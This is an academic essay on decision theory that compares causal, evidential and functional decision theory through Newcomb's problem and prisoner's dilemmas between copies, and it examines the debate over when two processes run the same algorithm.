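According to an ordinary causal graph, someone who has inspected both calculators completely should learn nothing more about one display from seeing the other. The probability that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168 would be 25%, and a ticket paying $100 if that happened would be worth $25. But no sensible person would pay ten cents for it. To correct this, Yudkowsky adds a latent variable for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

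The same addition gives a model of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent, Andy, is a mind running on a computer, and the predictor copies Andy and runs the copy through the same scene. A variable for the output of Andy's decision computation has one arrow to the simulated choice, which determines the contents of the box, and another to the real choice at 8:00. In timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky builds on this graph, the agent evaluates each possible output of that computation and returns the best one. In Yudkowsky's shorter statement, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the agent chooses as if controlling the result everywhere the computation runs, including in simulations, so Andy takes one box.

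Yudkowsky says that the variable represents uncertainty about a computation, and that this uncertainty behaves mathematically like uncertainty about a cause. He warns against reading the graph literally, as showing a piece of mathematics acting on the physical world. Including the variable does not commit him to the "Platonic existence" of computations. For objective reality, he refers readers to the diagrams physicists draw for particles.

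Functional decision theory is the successor to this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write its rule in nearly the same form as the rule for causal decision theory:

CDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: argmaxₐ E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

Here a is one of the available acts, and argmaxₐ means "the act that makes the following quantity largest". V is the value of the outcome and E is its expected value. The vertical bar means "given", and do( ) marks an intervention. Obs = x means the agent has observed x. P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what, which for FDT includes mathematical dependence as well as causation. The expression in quotation marks (underlined in the paper) is the *name* of a variable in the agent's model. That variable stands for whatever the FDT rule outputs given P, G and x. The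 definition isn't circular, because an agent can use the name before knowing the value.

The two rules differ in where the agent intervenes. As Levinstein and Soares (2020) describe it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an agent following one rule asks which output of its decision function would give the best outcome, while an agent following the other asks which physical action would. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one box" makes the probability of a full box 99%, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1%, so one-boxing has the better expected outcome under the first rule.

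The rules also treat observations differently. A CDT agent updates on what they see. An FDT agent uses what they see only to decide which variable to intervene on, and the effect is dramatic when the boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent can see the million. If the rule's output on seeing a full box is "one box", there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and filled the box, and a 1% chance that it made a mistake, in which case the agent faces an empty box and takes the $1,000. The expected value is

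0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

If the output is "two boxes", it is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

So the FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see the million. CDT and EDT agents both take everything, because they treat the content of the box as settled.

The statistics of a problem do not determine where the arrows from the logical variable should go. With the labels changed, the probabilities in Newcomb's problem also describe a case in which a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. A CDT agent can use the same common-cause graph for both problems. For an FDT agent, *Functional Decision Theory* draws an arrow from the rule's output to smoking but none to cancer, because tumour growth does not depend on what the rule outputs. The FDT agent therefore takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion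 case. This seems sensible, but it relies on someone already knowing how predictors and tumours work. The paper says that nobody has a general method for finding these dependencies from observation and experiment, and that this is perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

### A variable for the decision rule

MacDermott and colleagues keep the ordinary variables but use a *mechanised* causal graph, which gives each one an extra parent. This parent, called its mechanism, determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of the decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from D̃ to D and to the prediction's mechanism.

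The theories then correspond to different operations on the same picture. EDT conditions on D, so information flows back through D̃ to the prediction, and the agent takes one box. CDT intervenes on D, which cuts D off from D̃, and the agent takes both boxes. FDT intervenes on D̃, and the agent takes one box.

D̃ can be an ordinary physical thing. If the agent is a program, it could be the result of compiling the program's source code on a particular machine. An agent who accepts only physical causation takes one box in both the standard and the transparent problem if they pick the best decision rule instead of the best act and don't update on what they see. MacDermott and colleagues call this theory "updateless CDT". So one-boxing doesn't require a logical variable.

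The logical variable makes a difference when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program with identical source code. If intervening on D̃ means changing what the code compiles to on one machine, the twin is unaffected and updateless CDT defects. If it means changing this on every machine, the twin changes too and FDT cooperates. MacDermott and colleagues say that FDT has an "epistemic problem", since nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover the effects of the second kind of intervention.

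### One variable for both events

A still simpler model merges the choice and the prediction into one variable. Yudkowsky comes close to this when he discusses a predictor who runs a different computation from Andy's that is certain to give the same answer. The two computations can then share a single latent variable. If we also drop the separate variables for the two physical events, the only variable left has the values "one box" and "two boxes", with payoffs of $1,000,000 and $1,000 respectively. Choosing the value with the higher payoff means one-boxing.

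This merged variable is the best example in Newcomb's problem of a variable that doesn't name anything. The note in the predictor's book and the hand at 8:00 occur at different times and in different places, so the variable is neither of them. It works only while the two agree. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, it would have no value in one game out of a hundred, unless the modeller added another variable for the predictor's mistakes. The case for two-boxing can't be stated in this model, because it compares outcomes in which the prediction stays the same while the choice changes.

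Each model's advice depends on what the agent treats as something it can set. In the table, q is the agent's probability that the box is full, and the last row assumes a perfect predictor.

| Model | What the agent sets | Value of one box | Value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Choice | q × $1,000,000 | $1,000 more |
| Common cause | Disposition | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Logical variable | Output of the algorithm | $990,000 | $11,000 |
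| Mechanised graph | Choice | q × $1,000,000 | $1,000 more |
| Mechanised graph | Decision rule | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Single variable | Both events together | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

### Two games in one description

In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2018) argue that the usual wording of Newcomb's problem describes two different games. They use only two variables, the choice and the prediction, and ask what each player is free to set.

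In the one-boxer's game, the agent sets the probability of each choice, and the predictor's method fixes the probability of each prediction given the choice. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each prediction, and the agent sets the probability of each choice independently of the prediction. The best move is clearly to take one box in the first game and two in the second. Wolpert and Benford call the two-boxer "Realist", but the name has nothing to do with realism about variables.

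The choice can't be independent of the prediction in a game where the predictor is right 99% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers. If the choice is independent and the predictor forecasts two-boxing with probability r, the forecast is right for a fraction r of two-boxers and 1 − r of one-boxers. These fractions add up to 1, but 99% accuracy about both groups requires them to add up to 1.98. The only exception is when the agent is certain to make one particular choice, so that one of the groups is empty. Wolpert and Benford prove that the conflict arises for any accuracy above one half.

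It doesn't matter that the prediction comes before the choice. The equations contain no times, so the "predictor" could just as well look at the choice afterwards. In that version, the one-boxer worries that the predictor can see what they did, while the two-boxer has to believe that they can hide it completely, which makes two-boxing look strange.

But Wolpert and Benford's second game isn't a fair picture of most two-boxers. Neal objects that it discards the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, the predictor's skill. A two-boxer can accept that the choice and the prediction are correlated and deny only that one causes the other. For example, the common-cause model includes the full 99% correlation and still yields two-boxing when the agent intervenes on the choice. Wolpert and Benford wanted to resolve the paradox with probability theory alone, without appealing to causation, but their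 result shows that this can't give the two-boxer everything they want. Heckerman and Shachter's theorem about unresponsive variables points to the same conclusion. A two-boxer can answer both results by saying that probabilities without causal arrows leave out what matters.

### The problem in 2026

Two papers from 2026 try to settle the matter by saying more precisely what the problem is. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes Newcomb's problem as a set of equations. There are separate variables for the act, the prediction, the decision theory the agent follows, the agent's own model of the situation, and other traits the predictor uses, such as age and education. The payoff is

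U = xA + z(1 − Y),

where x is the small sum and z the large one. A is 1 if the agent takes both boxes, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects that.

Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory does better than another without saying what "better" means. He proposes to imagine a policymaker who could make everyone follow the same theory, and to ask which theory would leave people richest on average. If everyone follows CDT, they all collect x, but they may also make the predictor more likely to expect two-boxing. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when people follow CDT rather than EDT. CDT then does better if

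Δ < x/z,

which with the usual sums is 0.001. If the predictor detects which theory an agent follows, and is right with probability p in both cases, then Δ = 2p − 1, and EDT does better once p is above 0.5005. This is the same threshold at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing.

A predictor can meet one threshold without meeting the other, however. Suppose the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, and these happen to correlate with people's decision theories. It could be very accurate, but its predictions wouldn't change if the policymaker changed everyone's theory, so Δ would be zero and CDT would do better. A predictor that reads body language or brain activity might be equally accurate and have a Δ close to 1. So the predictor's accuracy, the only thing most versions of the story specify, doesn't determine the answer to Sjölander's question.

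Neal asks instead what a single participant should do, and considers only cases that could really happen. A predictor using ordinary statistical patterns in people's characteristics could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. The participants get plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled, since otherwise their deliberation might influence the prediction. Neal thinks people should take both boxes in these cases.

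Near-perfect prediction is another matter. Neal argues that the only way to achieve it would be to simulate the participant's thoughts. If a simulated mind is conscious, then somebody wondering whether to take one box or two can't tell whether they are the participant or the simulation. In the second case, their choice happens before the predictor fills the box and causes it to be filled. To put figures on this, suppose they give probability s to being the simulation, and care how much money the real participant gets. Taking one box is better if

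s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which holds whenever s is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. CDT therefore recommends one box, and Neal concludes that it gives the right answer in every version of the problem. He gets there without a logical variable and without changing the theory. He only changes what "my choice" might refer to.

Sjölander and Neal can give different advice about the same case without contradicting each other, because Sjölander advises a policymaker and Neal advises a participant. Suppose a predictor reads people's decision theories from their body language and is right 70% of the time. Δ is then 0.4, so Sjölander's policymaker should promote EDT. Neal would still advise a participant to take both boxes.

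### Choosing between models that predict equally well

On a non-realist reading, nobody has to find out which of these graphs is true. A variable such as "the output of my algorithm" is worth using if it helps the agent predict things, and an agent can use different variables for different purposes. Several authors talk this way. *Functional Decision Theory* compares the scenarios an agent imagines when making a decision to notes on scratch paper, which are useful and soon thrown away, and it takes no position on what computations are. But Yudkowsky also talks like a realist when he describes timeless decision diagrams as "more true in the sense of better representing physical reality" than their rivals.

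Prediction rules out some models, but not enough of them. The graph without a logical variable values a worthless ticket at $25, and the single-variable model fails when the predictor makes mistakes. But the common-cause, logical and mechanised models can all perfectly fit a record of 10,000 games in which half the people took one box and the predictor predicted 99% of each half correctly. A longer record wouldn't distinguish between them. Yet intervening on the choice favours taking two boxes, while intervening on the disposition, the rule or the output favours taking one. If a model only needs to predict well, there seems to be no basis for preferring either recommendation.

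Yudkowsky accepts much of this and calls EDT, CDT and timeless decision theory "eternally unfalsifiable". Each correctly predicts what happens after the act the agent performs, and they differ only about acts the agent doesn't perform.

One reply is that the models make many more predictions than the record can test. MacDermott and colleagues describe how an agent could collect the data each theory needs. For EDT, it is enough to watch similar people play. For CDT, an experimenter has to assign acts at random in a way the predictor couldn't have foreseen. For updateless CDT, the experimenter randomly assigns decision rules instead. People assigned to take both boxes would probably finish $1,000 ahead on average, and people assigned a one-boxing rule before the predictor examined them would probably finish $979,000 ahead. One-boxers and two-boxers can agree on both results and still disagree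 about which experiment is more like a person making up their own mind, which neither experiment tests.

Yudkowsky tries to show that causal agents make bad predictions in practice. Suppose the box has been full in 63 of the last 100 games, and a causal agent who hasn't yet decided gives it a 63% chance of being full. The predictor offers a third option of taking both boxes and also betting $100 that the box is full, with a return of $500 if it is. The agent values the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But the predictor foresees that the agent will take both boxes, so the box is empty and the agent's bad prediction loses them $100. As Yudkowsky says, however, a causal agent who knows in advance that they will take both boxes expects an empty box and turns down the bet. So the example counts against ignoring what one knows about oneself, which a careful two-boxer doesn't do.

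Another reply is to judge the models by how well their users do. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* treats counterfactuals as unobservable constructs that we may build in whatever way makes for a winning theory. Two-boxers answer that their act dominates, meaning that it pays more whatever is in the box. *Functional Decision Theory* replies that every way of imagining alternatives has its own kind of dominance. If the prediction varies with the choice, one-boxing dominates. That seems right, but what counts as winning also depends on the comparison, since one-boxers do better than other people who played the game, while two-boxers do better than they would have done by choosing differently with the same box.

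A more promising reply is that the models are used to answer different questions. "Which act should I perform?" is about the choice variable, and "What kind of agent should I be?" is about the disposition or the decision rule. Neal's participant is asking the first question and Sjölander's policymaker the second. Someone could consistently hope that their children grow up to be one-boxers and still think that anyone who reaches the boxes should take both. On this view, two models can fit the same record and give different advice without conflicting.

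This removes the contradiction, but a person in front of the boxes still has to act. The two-boxer says that by 8:00 it is too late to choose what kind of agent to have been at 7:00, so only the act is left to decide. The one-boxer says that deliberating *is* running the decision rule, so the rule's output is still being worked out at 8:00. Records of past games can't settle this disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares say that imagining a different act with the same rule output is like imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048 while the sum remains 7,336. The two-boxer can answer that people sometimes act out of character, just as calculators sometimes break.

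Realism about the variables wouldn't settle which one the agent should treat as open, either. In a mechanised graph of a program playing Newcomb's problem, the act and the compiled rule are both physical things, and the physical state fixes both. Physical facts do help when the problem's description leaves something out, such as whether the predictor runs simulations or would notice a change in someone's decision theory. A non-realist has just as much reason to want to know these things, because they change what the agent should expect to find in the box.

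## Whether two processes run the same algorithm

The logical variable in functional decision theory has an arrow to every place where the agent's algorithm runs, so whoever draws the graph has to know which places those are. In *Functional Decision Theory*, the rule is that two physical systems depend on a common variable when they compute the same function. This matters most in a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Two copies of one agent sit in separate rooms and can't communicate. Each cooperates or defects, and each cares only about its own money. One copy's payoffs are:

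| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If the two choices are separate variables, defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other copy does. If they are one variable, the copies must both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating pays $999,000 more. The advice therefore depends on whether the two rooms contain one algorithm or two. Levinstein and Soares concede that a full statement of FDT will need a "non-trivial theory" of algorithmic similarity. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that there is no fact for such a theory to describe.

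### MacAskill's calculators

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator displays 4 and the foreign one displays −4. If people in the foreign country use the minus sign as we do, their calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the result, which is a different algorithm. If the mark means "positive" there, both calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation.

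MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign machine is "really" running. There are just two physical processes, whose inputs and outputs people can interpret in different ways. He applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent. Whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm depends on how someone interprets its symbols, so FDT recommends one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

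Philosophers have proposed accounts of when a physical process performs a given computation, and MacAskill says a convincing one would be FDT's best defence. But most of these accounts pair physical states with computational states, and there are usually many ways to do this, so a single process runs many algorithms at once. Suppose something in the US economy happened to have the same structure as the agent's decision algorithm. An agent who imagined a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, which could change the value of taking one box for reasons unrelated to the boxes.

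The minus sign is a smaller problem than it first appears, because anyone who sees 4 on one calculator can infer −4 on the other, whichever notation they use. MacAskill anticipates replies of this kind and says that the same problem affects any account of when one process's output depends on another's. But in Newcomb's problem, a physical state of the predictor's machine determines whether the box is filled, however anyone interprets that state. Suppose the machine lights a red lamp when the simulated agent takes one box, and the red lamp triggers the payment. Deciding that red means "two boxes" doesn't change what the lamp triggers, so an agent who knows how the lamp is connected to the money doesn't need to interpret it.

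The economy example is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on notation. Someone could list the ten steps a calculator took to add 2 and 2, list a stock's closing prices on ten successive days, and pair them off. The pairing would be accurate but useless, since it implies nothing about what the stock would have done if someone had entered 2 + 3. To rule out such pairings, we have to require that the match also hold for inputs and outputs that didn't occur.

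Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who commented on MacAskill's essay, replies that this indeterminacy affects other decision theories too, and that FDT is at least an attempt to deal with it. For example, he says EDT runs into trouble with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own actions. But this doesn't help FDT against CDT, whose followers only need to know what their acts cause, not whether two processes run the same algorithm.

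### Sameness among programs

The question is difficult even when everyone agrees on what the symbols mean. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) describes two standard tests from computer science. Under the first, two programs are equivalent if they always give the same output for the same input, so a fast method for finding the cheapest network that links a set of points counts as the same algorithm as a brute-force search through every possible network. Under the second, programs are equivalent only if their code is identical, so renaming a variable would produce a new algorithm.

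People usually mean something in between. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially the same". Two versions of mergesort count as the same algorithm, but mergesort and quicksort don't, even though both sort any list. The book acknowledges "something subjective" in where the boundary falls. An earlier paper, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), argues that no precise equivalence relation could capture the intuitive idea. The 2025 paper of the same name instead measures how far apart two programs are, using chains of transformations that preserve what a program computes.

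The two standard tests for whether processes run the same algorithm, identical code and identical input-output behavior, are both too strict for FDT. A commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* calls algorithmic similarity FDT's "other unsolved problem" and says that without a solution, an FDT agent reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself, down to the source code. The input-output test is too strict because two agents compute different functions even if they would choose differently only in one game that they will never play.

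But if the test covers only the game at hand, it counts too many processes as the same algorithm. A machine that always prints "cooperate" gives the same output as an agent who thinks hard and then cooperates. The agent would be foolish to treat the machine as a copy of itself, since the machine would still cooperate if the agent defected.

Near-copies are the most common case in practice. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) uses the examples of a person and their brother, and two successive versions of the AI model Claude. It argues that nothing could determine whether one brother's algorithm would have a different output if the other's did.

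### How far the variable reaches

Schwarz makes a related complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 referee report that he published on his blog. MacAskill worries that nobody can determine which systems run the algorithm. Schwarz objects that even if somebody could, imagining a different output would change too many of them. An FDT agent who considers taking both boxes has to suppose that FDT recommends taking both, in which case every FDT agent in history who faced that problem would have done the same.

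He illustrates this with a case he calls Procreation. Someone is wondering whether to have children and knows that having them would make their life miserable. They have reason to believe that their father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that this person would never have been born.

Suppose they value a childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 90 and never existing at 0. Let p be the probability that they would not exist if FDT recommended against children. Under FDT, having children is worth 90 and not having them is worth 100(1 − p), so FDT recommends having children whenever p is above 10%. A CDT agent in the same position stays childless and gets the life worth 100.

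A reader of the blog objected that if each generation had children only for this reason, the first ancestor, who had no FDT parent to worry about, would have chosen not to have children, and none of the descendants would exist. Schwarz answered that he meant the link between father and child to be probabilistic, and that in this version he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better.

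He also asks what the agent should hold fixed. Suppose FDT actually recommends one act in one type of problem and another act in a second type. If imagining a different recommendation in the first also changes the recommendation in the second, an agent facing the first problem might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in the second.

Schwarz suggests that the agent should instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. That supposition could be true or false in the ordinary way, and it mentions no algorithm. It is close to the disposition variable in the common-cause model of Newcomb's problem. It would remove the difficulty in Procreation, unless the child's disposition were evidence about the father's. But it doesn't settle the prisoner's dilemma between copies, because a copy that supposes it is the kind of agent who cooperates still has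 to decide whether to suppose the same about the other.

### Wherever someone reasons out the result

Nate Soares, one of FDT's originators, treats the algorithm as much smaller than the person. A predictor may be able to tell that someone would take one box without having any idea what picture they would draw on a whiteboard. Soares counts accurate reasoning about what a decision procedure will conclude as running that procedure, even if the reasoner doesn't simulate the whole person.

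Two strangers can share a procedure in this sense. Soares's example is a stag hunt, a game in which both players do best if they hunt a stag together, but a player who hunts one alone catches nothing. If both players recognise the game, do the same short calculation and choose the stag, that calculation determines both choices. Soares denies that either player controls the other. The players would not match if they had to draw identical pictures, because what each drew would depend on personal details that the other lacks.

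This makes sense of the claim in *Functional Decision Theory* that the agent has a "twin" in the predictor's mind. It also applies to MacAskill's example of a predictor that beats chance just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Such a predictor hasn't reasoned out anyone's decision, so by Soares's criterion it doesn't run the agent's procedure, and an FDT agent should take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the usual case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

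MacAskill also describes cases in between. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion in the smoking problem, makes people more likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends two boxes. If the money appears because somebody checks for the condition and fills the box for anyone who has it, an agent is making predictions, and FDT would presumably recommend one box. He then imagines a checker who only partly understands what they are doing, or a condition that gradually becomes more like a mind. At some point, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation. Soares's criterion doesn't identify that point, because people can reason about a decision more or less fully.

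### A test instead of a definition

A 2026 proposal called pragmatic FDT does without a definition of sameness. Two processes count as equivalent if someone can build the equivalence, which means finding an invertible map, φ, that pairs the inputs of one process with the inputs of the other and does the same for their outputs. Let f be the agent's decision process, which turns an input x into an act, and let g be the other process. The test is whether

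g(φ(x)) = φ(f(x))

for every input the map covers. In other words, translating the input and running g must give the same result as running f and translating the output. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and reverses the sign of the outputs. The ordinary machine gives 4, φ turns this into −4, and the foreign machine does show −4. The calculators pass, and nobody has to ask what the minus sign means abroad.

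The map doesn't have to cover everything. Two negotiators might match only in how they respond to a very low offer, for example. An agent applies the test in four steps:

1. Work out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth. This is the default.
2. Look for maps that are probably correct. The agent can compare code, try many inputs in an effort to make the two processes disagree, or check a predictor's record with randomised trials.
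3. For each map, find the decision rule f with the highest expected value, assuming that adopting f also sets the other process to the matching rule, φ∘f∘φ⁻¹ (translate the input back, apply f, and translate the result). This assumption gets a weight equal to the probability that the map is correct. The default causal picture gets the remaining weight.
4. Adopt the best of these rules if it beats the default. Otherwise, follow CDT.

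A map that beats the default is called *exploitable*. This requirement excludes the US economy, since nobody has found an exploitable map between it and a brain. It also excludes a gene that merely correlates with two-boxing, unless someone sees the gene change with the decision.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let p be the probability that the other player is a copy, and let c be the probability that the other player cooperates according to the default picture. Then the two options are worth:

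Defecting by default: c × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Cooperating: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × c × $1,000,000

Cooperating is better if p(1 − c) > 0.001. If c is one half, the player should cooperate when the chance that the other player is a copy is more than 0.2%.

However, the steps as written go wrong when c is close to 1. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate values defecting at $1,001,000 and cooperating at $1,000,000, so it defects. If the other player is a copy, it also defects, and both get $1,000. The mistake is to value the default act as if the map had no chance of being correct. A natural repair is to give the map the same weight when valuing both acts. Defecting is then worth $1,000 + (1 − p) × c × $1,000,000, and cooperating is better whenever p > 0.001, for any c.

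MacAskill's point about sudden changes in advice also applies to Pragmatic FDT, which adds further changes. It recommends taking both boxes against a predictor who looks only at nationality, and usually against a shrewd person relying on instinct, but one box against a predictor who runs a full simulation. If the agent becomes clever enough to tell whether it is in the simulation, the best rule is to take one box there and both boxes in reality. Each change occurs where an exploitable map appears or changes.

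The best act can change suddenly for ordinary reasons. A slightly higher chance of rain can make an umbrella worth carrying. Likewise, if the probability that a map is correct rises gradually along MacAskill's series, the best act can change at one point without a jump in that probability. But the test's results depend on the assumption in the third step that adopting a rule also *sets* the other process. A causal decision theorist can accept every map an agent finds and still reject that assumption.

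### Drawing the box around both copies

In *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*, Wentworth tries to reach a similar conclusion by first asking when it is valid to describe running code as an agent, rather than how an agent should choose. Such a description replaces all the loops, function calls and arithmetic with a single high-level statement that the output maximises some objective, given the input.

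His general condition for leaving out details is that, once we know the high-level variables, the details omitted from one component are independent of those omitted from another. In symbols, if h₁ and h₂ are the high-level variables and d₁ and d₂ are the omitted details,

P(d₁, d₂ | h₁, h₂) = P(d₁ | h₁, h₂) × P(d₂ | h₁, h₂).

Astronomers can treat distant stars as points because the plasma in one star is almost independent of the plasma in another, given each star's mass, momentum and position. This approximation fails if two stars come close enough to tear each other apart.

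Two copies made from one source code violate this condition. Suppose the programmer tossed a coin to decide whether the code would examine "cooperate" or "defect" first. The statement that each copy maximises its own payoff omits this order, so an observer who hasn't read the code gives each order a probability of 50%. If the omitted details were independent, there would be a 25% chance that both copies examine "cooperate" first. The actual chance is 50%, because the copies share the code. Wentworth compares them to two organisms of one species, whose genomes carry information about each other.

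So a box drawn around one copy omits details that are correlated with something outside the box. Wentworth solves this by drawing a single box around both copies and their source code. The shared details are then all inside the box, so the correlation between the copies no longer crosses a boundary.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the two ways of drawing boxes give the two answers from the start of this section. With a box around each copy, there are two outputs and four possible outcomes, and defecting is better for each copy whatever the other does. With one box around both, there is only one output, and the combined agent cooperates because "cooperate" is worth $1,000,000 to each copy and "defect" is worth $1,000.

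Wentworth adds that the combined system must maximise something to be an agent, so grouping all the computers that run an arbitrary script isn't enough to make them one. Here, the copies are selfish, but they agree that mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. If mutual cooperation benefited only the first copy and mutual defection benefited only the second, the combined system would still have a single output, but it wouldn't be clear what it was maximising.

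Gary Drescher, who wrote the decision theory book *Good and Real*, raises a similar difficulty about a prisoner's dilemma between himself and Yudkowsky. Drescher agrees that they both approximately run a common decision computation. But he hesitates to identify himself with it, because he cares about his own points and not Yudkowsky's, and the common computation lacks that bias. He would rather reason as himself that if he cooperates, Yudkowsky will too.

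Wentworth's condition works well on MacAskill's examples, though he doesn't discuss them. The two calculators have nearly identical circuits, so their omitted details are correlated whatever the minus sign means. There is no reason to expect a similar correlation between a person's brain and the US economy.

But the condition depends on what someone knows. An observer who has read the code is certain which option each copy examines first, and two quantities that are both certain are trivially independent. The order of examination therefore doesn't stop this observer from drawing a separate box around each copy. Wentworth gives the copies full knowledge of their situation, so he has to treat the structure of the code as a variable, as if it could have been different. This fits the non-realist view that the number of variables depends partly on the modeller's information, and is awkward for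 a realist, who wants it to depend only on what is in the two rooms.

### The gaps Wentworth admits

Wentworth acknowledges that the payoffs depend only on what the copies do, so it is unclear why an agent should care that its description omits a correlation between their internal details. He tentatively answers that the agent doesn't yet know what it will do, so knowing that the copies' code is similar gives it information about how similarly they will behave. He calls this "hand-wavy" and says he doesn't yet see why this kind of validity matters.

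The coin-toss example suggests that the correlation matters only sometimes. The order of examination affects the choice if the code picks the first option that seems good enough, but not if it always compares both options and takes the better one. In the second case, ignoring the correlation does no harm.

An observer who is unsure about the choice itself has a stronger reason to use one variable, because treating the choices of two deterministic copies with identical inputs as independent would repeat the mistake of overpricing the ticket on the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune. This is a good reason for someone forecasting the game, but it doesn't yet give a player a reason to cooperate.

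The other gap is convergence, where two programs with no shared history might end up computing the same function, just as unrelated species can evolve similar wings. Their omitted details would be uncorrelated, so Wentworth's condition would allow a box around each and favour defection, even though the programs behave identically. Wentworth defers here to Demski's argument that agents should care about behaviour that is correlated for a reason, not about code that happens to match. In his example, treating two distant stars as points would do no harm if their flares happened to coincide once, but would be a mistake if observing flares on one systematically improved predictions about the other.

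This doesn't fully deal with convergence, which often isn't a coincidence. Two well-made calculators of different designs agree about 6,288 + 1,048 because there is only one right answer. Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly allow calculators of different designs to depend on the same logical variable, so Wentworth's condition seems to cover fewer cases than theirs.

The condition has the unexpected benefit of explaining why an agent might want to act randomly. Private coin tosses can make one copy's internal details independent of the other's, and it may then be valid to describe the copies as two agents.

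### Choice in the first person

In a comment on Wentworth's post, Taylor, who has also proposed alternatives to logical counterfactuals, argues that Wentworth's approach leaves out the chooser's point of view because it relates high-level and low-level descriptions that are both in the third person. By contrast, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of expected utility is about "you" deciding between options with different consequences. Applying it to someone else requires guessing what that person expects each option to lead to. Decision problems are also worded from the chooser's point of view, with "you" in a room choosing between banknotes on "the" table.

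In her view, the paradox of determinism and free will arises when people ask whether this kind of description is true of a physical world described in the third person. She thinks reconciling the two may be impossible if physics is purely third-personal, but may be possible if physics is also first-personal, meaning that physical things are things someone can observe and affect. Wentworth replied that the first-person element was largely what he had been trying to get rid of, and he was looking for third-person foundations for both probability and utility maximisation.

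Taylor's objection identifies what is missing in the prisoner's dilemma. Someone watching both rooms can describe the copies with one variable and predict the game correctly, but this doesn't establish whether the copy in the first room can choose the joint output. The same person could accurately describe two barometers in the same town with one variable without concluding that tapping one would move the other.

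### Does the arbitrariness just move into the advice?

Drescher raised this problem for an early version of updateless decision theory, a relative of FDT developed by Wei Dai. The theory represents the world as a program that calls the agent's code, S, wherever that code runs. Drescher asked when two real computations should be represented by the same variable in such a program. They can run on different hardware, use different methods and give different outputs for inputs that never come up, so he saw "quite a bit of latitude" in calling them equivalent.

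He then rewrote Dai's program for the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Leaving out some details, the two programs differ as follows, where S₁ is a fixed copy of the agent's code:

| | What determines the prediction | What determines the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Dai's program | S, on seeing a full box | S, on seeing a full box |
| Drescher's alternative | S₁, on seeing a full box | S, on seeing a full box |

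If S and S₁ are the same, both programs produce the same result when run. But to compare its options, the agent imagines S giving different outputs. In Dai's program, this changes the prediction too, so one-boxing looks better. In the other program, the prediction stays the same, so two-boxing looks better. Drescher thought Dai's program was right, but that someone still had to explain why. Otherwise, the modeller assumes the answer by deciding which computations share a name.

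This difficulty remains. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) recommends writing both agent and environment as programs because this makes logical dependence "extremely obvious". The dependence does become obvious, but only after the programmer has decided whether to write S or S₁.

Drescher's example also weakens the case for realism. S and S₁ have identical code, so they run the same algorithm by any test, yet a two-boxer can still let one vary while holding the other fixed. Even if a realist refuted MacAskill and found a physical fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm, they would still have to argue that the two should change together. Denying that there is such a fact therefore weakens the non-realist's position less than MacAskill's objection suggests.

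A non-realist, who only needs variables to be useful, doesn't have to discover what the foreign calculator is "really" computing and can ignore pairings that predict nothing, such as the one with the stock prices. A commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* defends this attitude by distinguishing between using a model to decide and claiming that it is literally true of physical reality.

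Near-copies also become easier to handle, because nobody has to decide whether the brothers run the same algorithm. The payoffs match those in Newcomb's problem, so cooperating has the higher conditional expected value if a player's brother is more than 50.05% likely to make the same choice.

But that is EDT's calculation, and it treats every correlation alike. At least in the simplest version of EDT, it also implies that people should avoid smoking in the lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares designed FDT to cooperate with a twin *and* smoke, so FDT needs some way to distinguish the two cases. Predictive usefulness alone can't distinguish them, because both correlations are useful for prediction.

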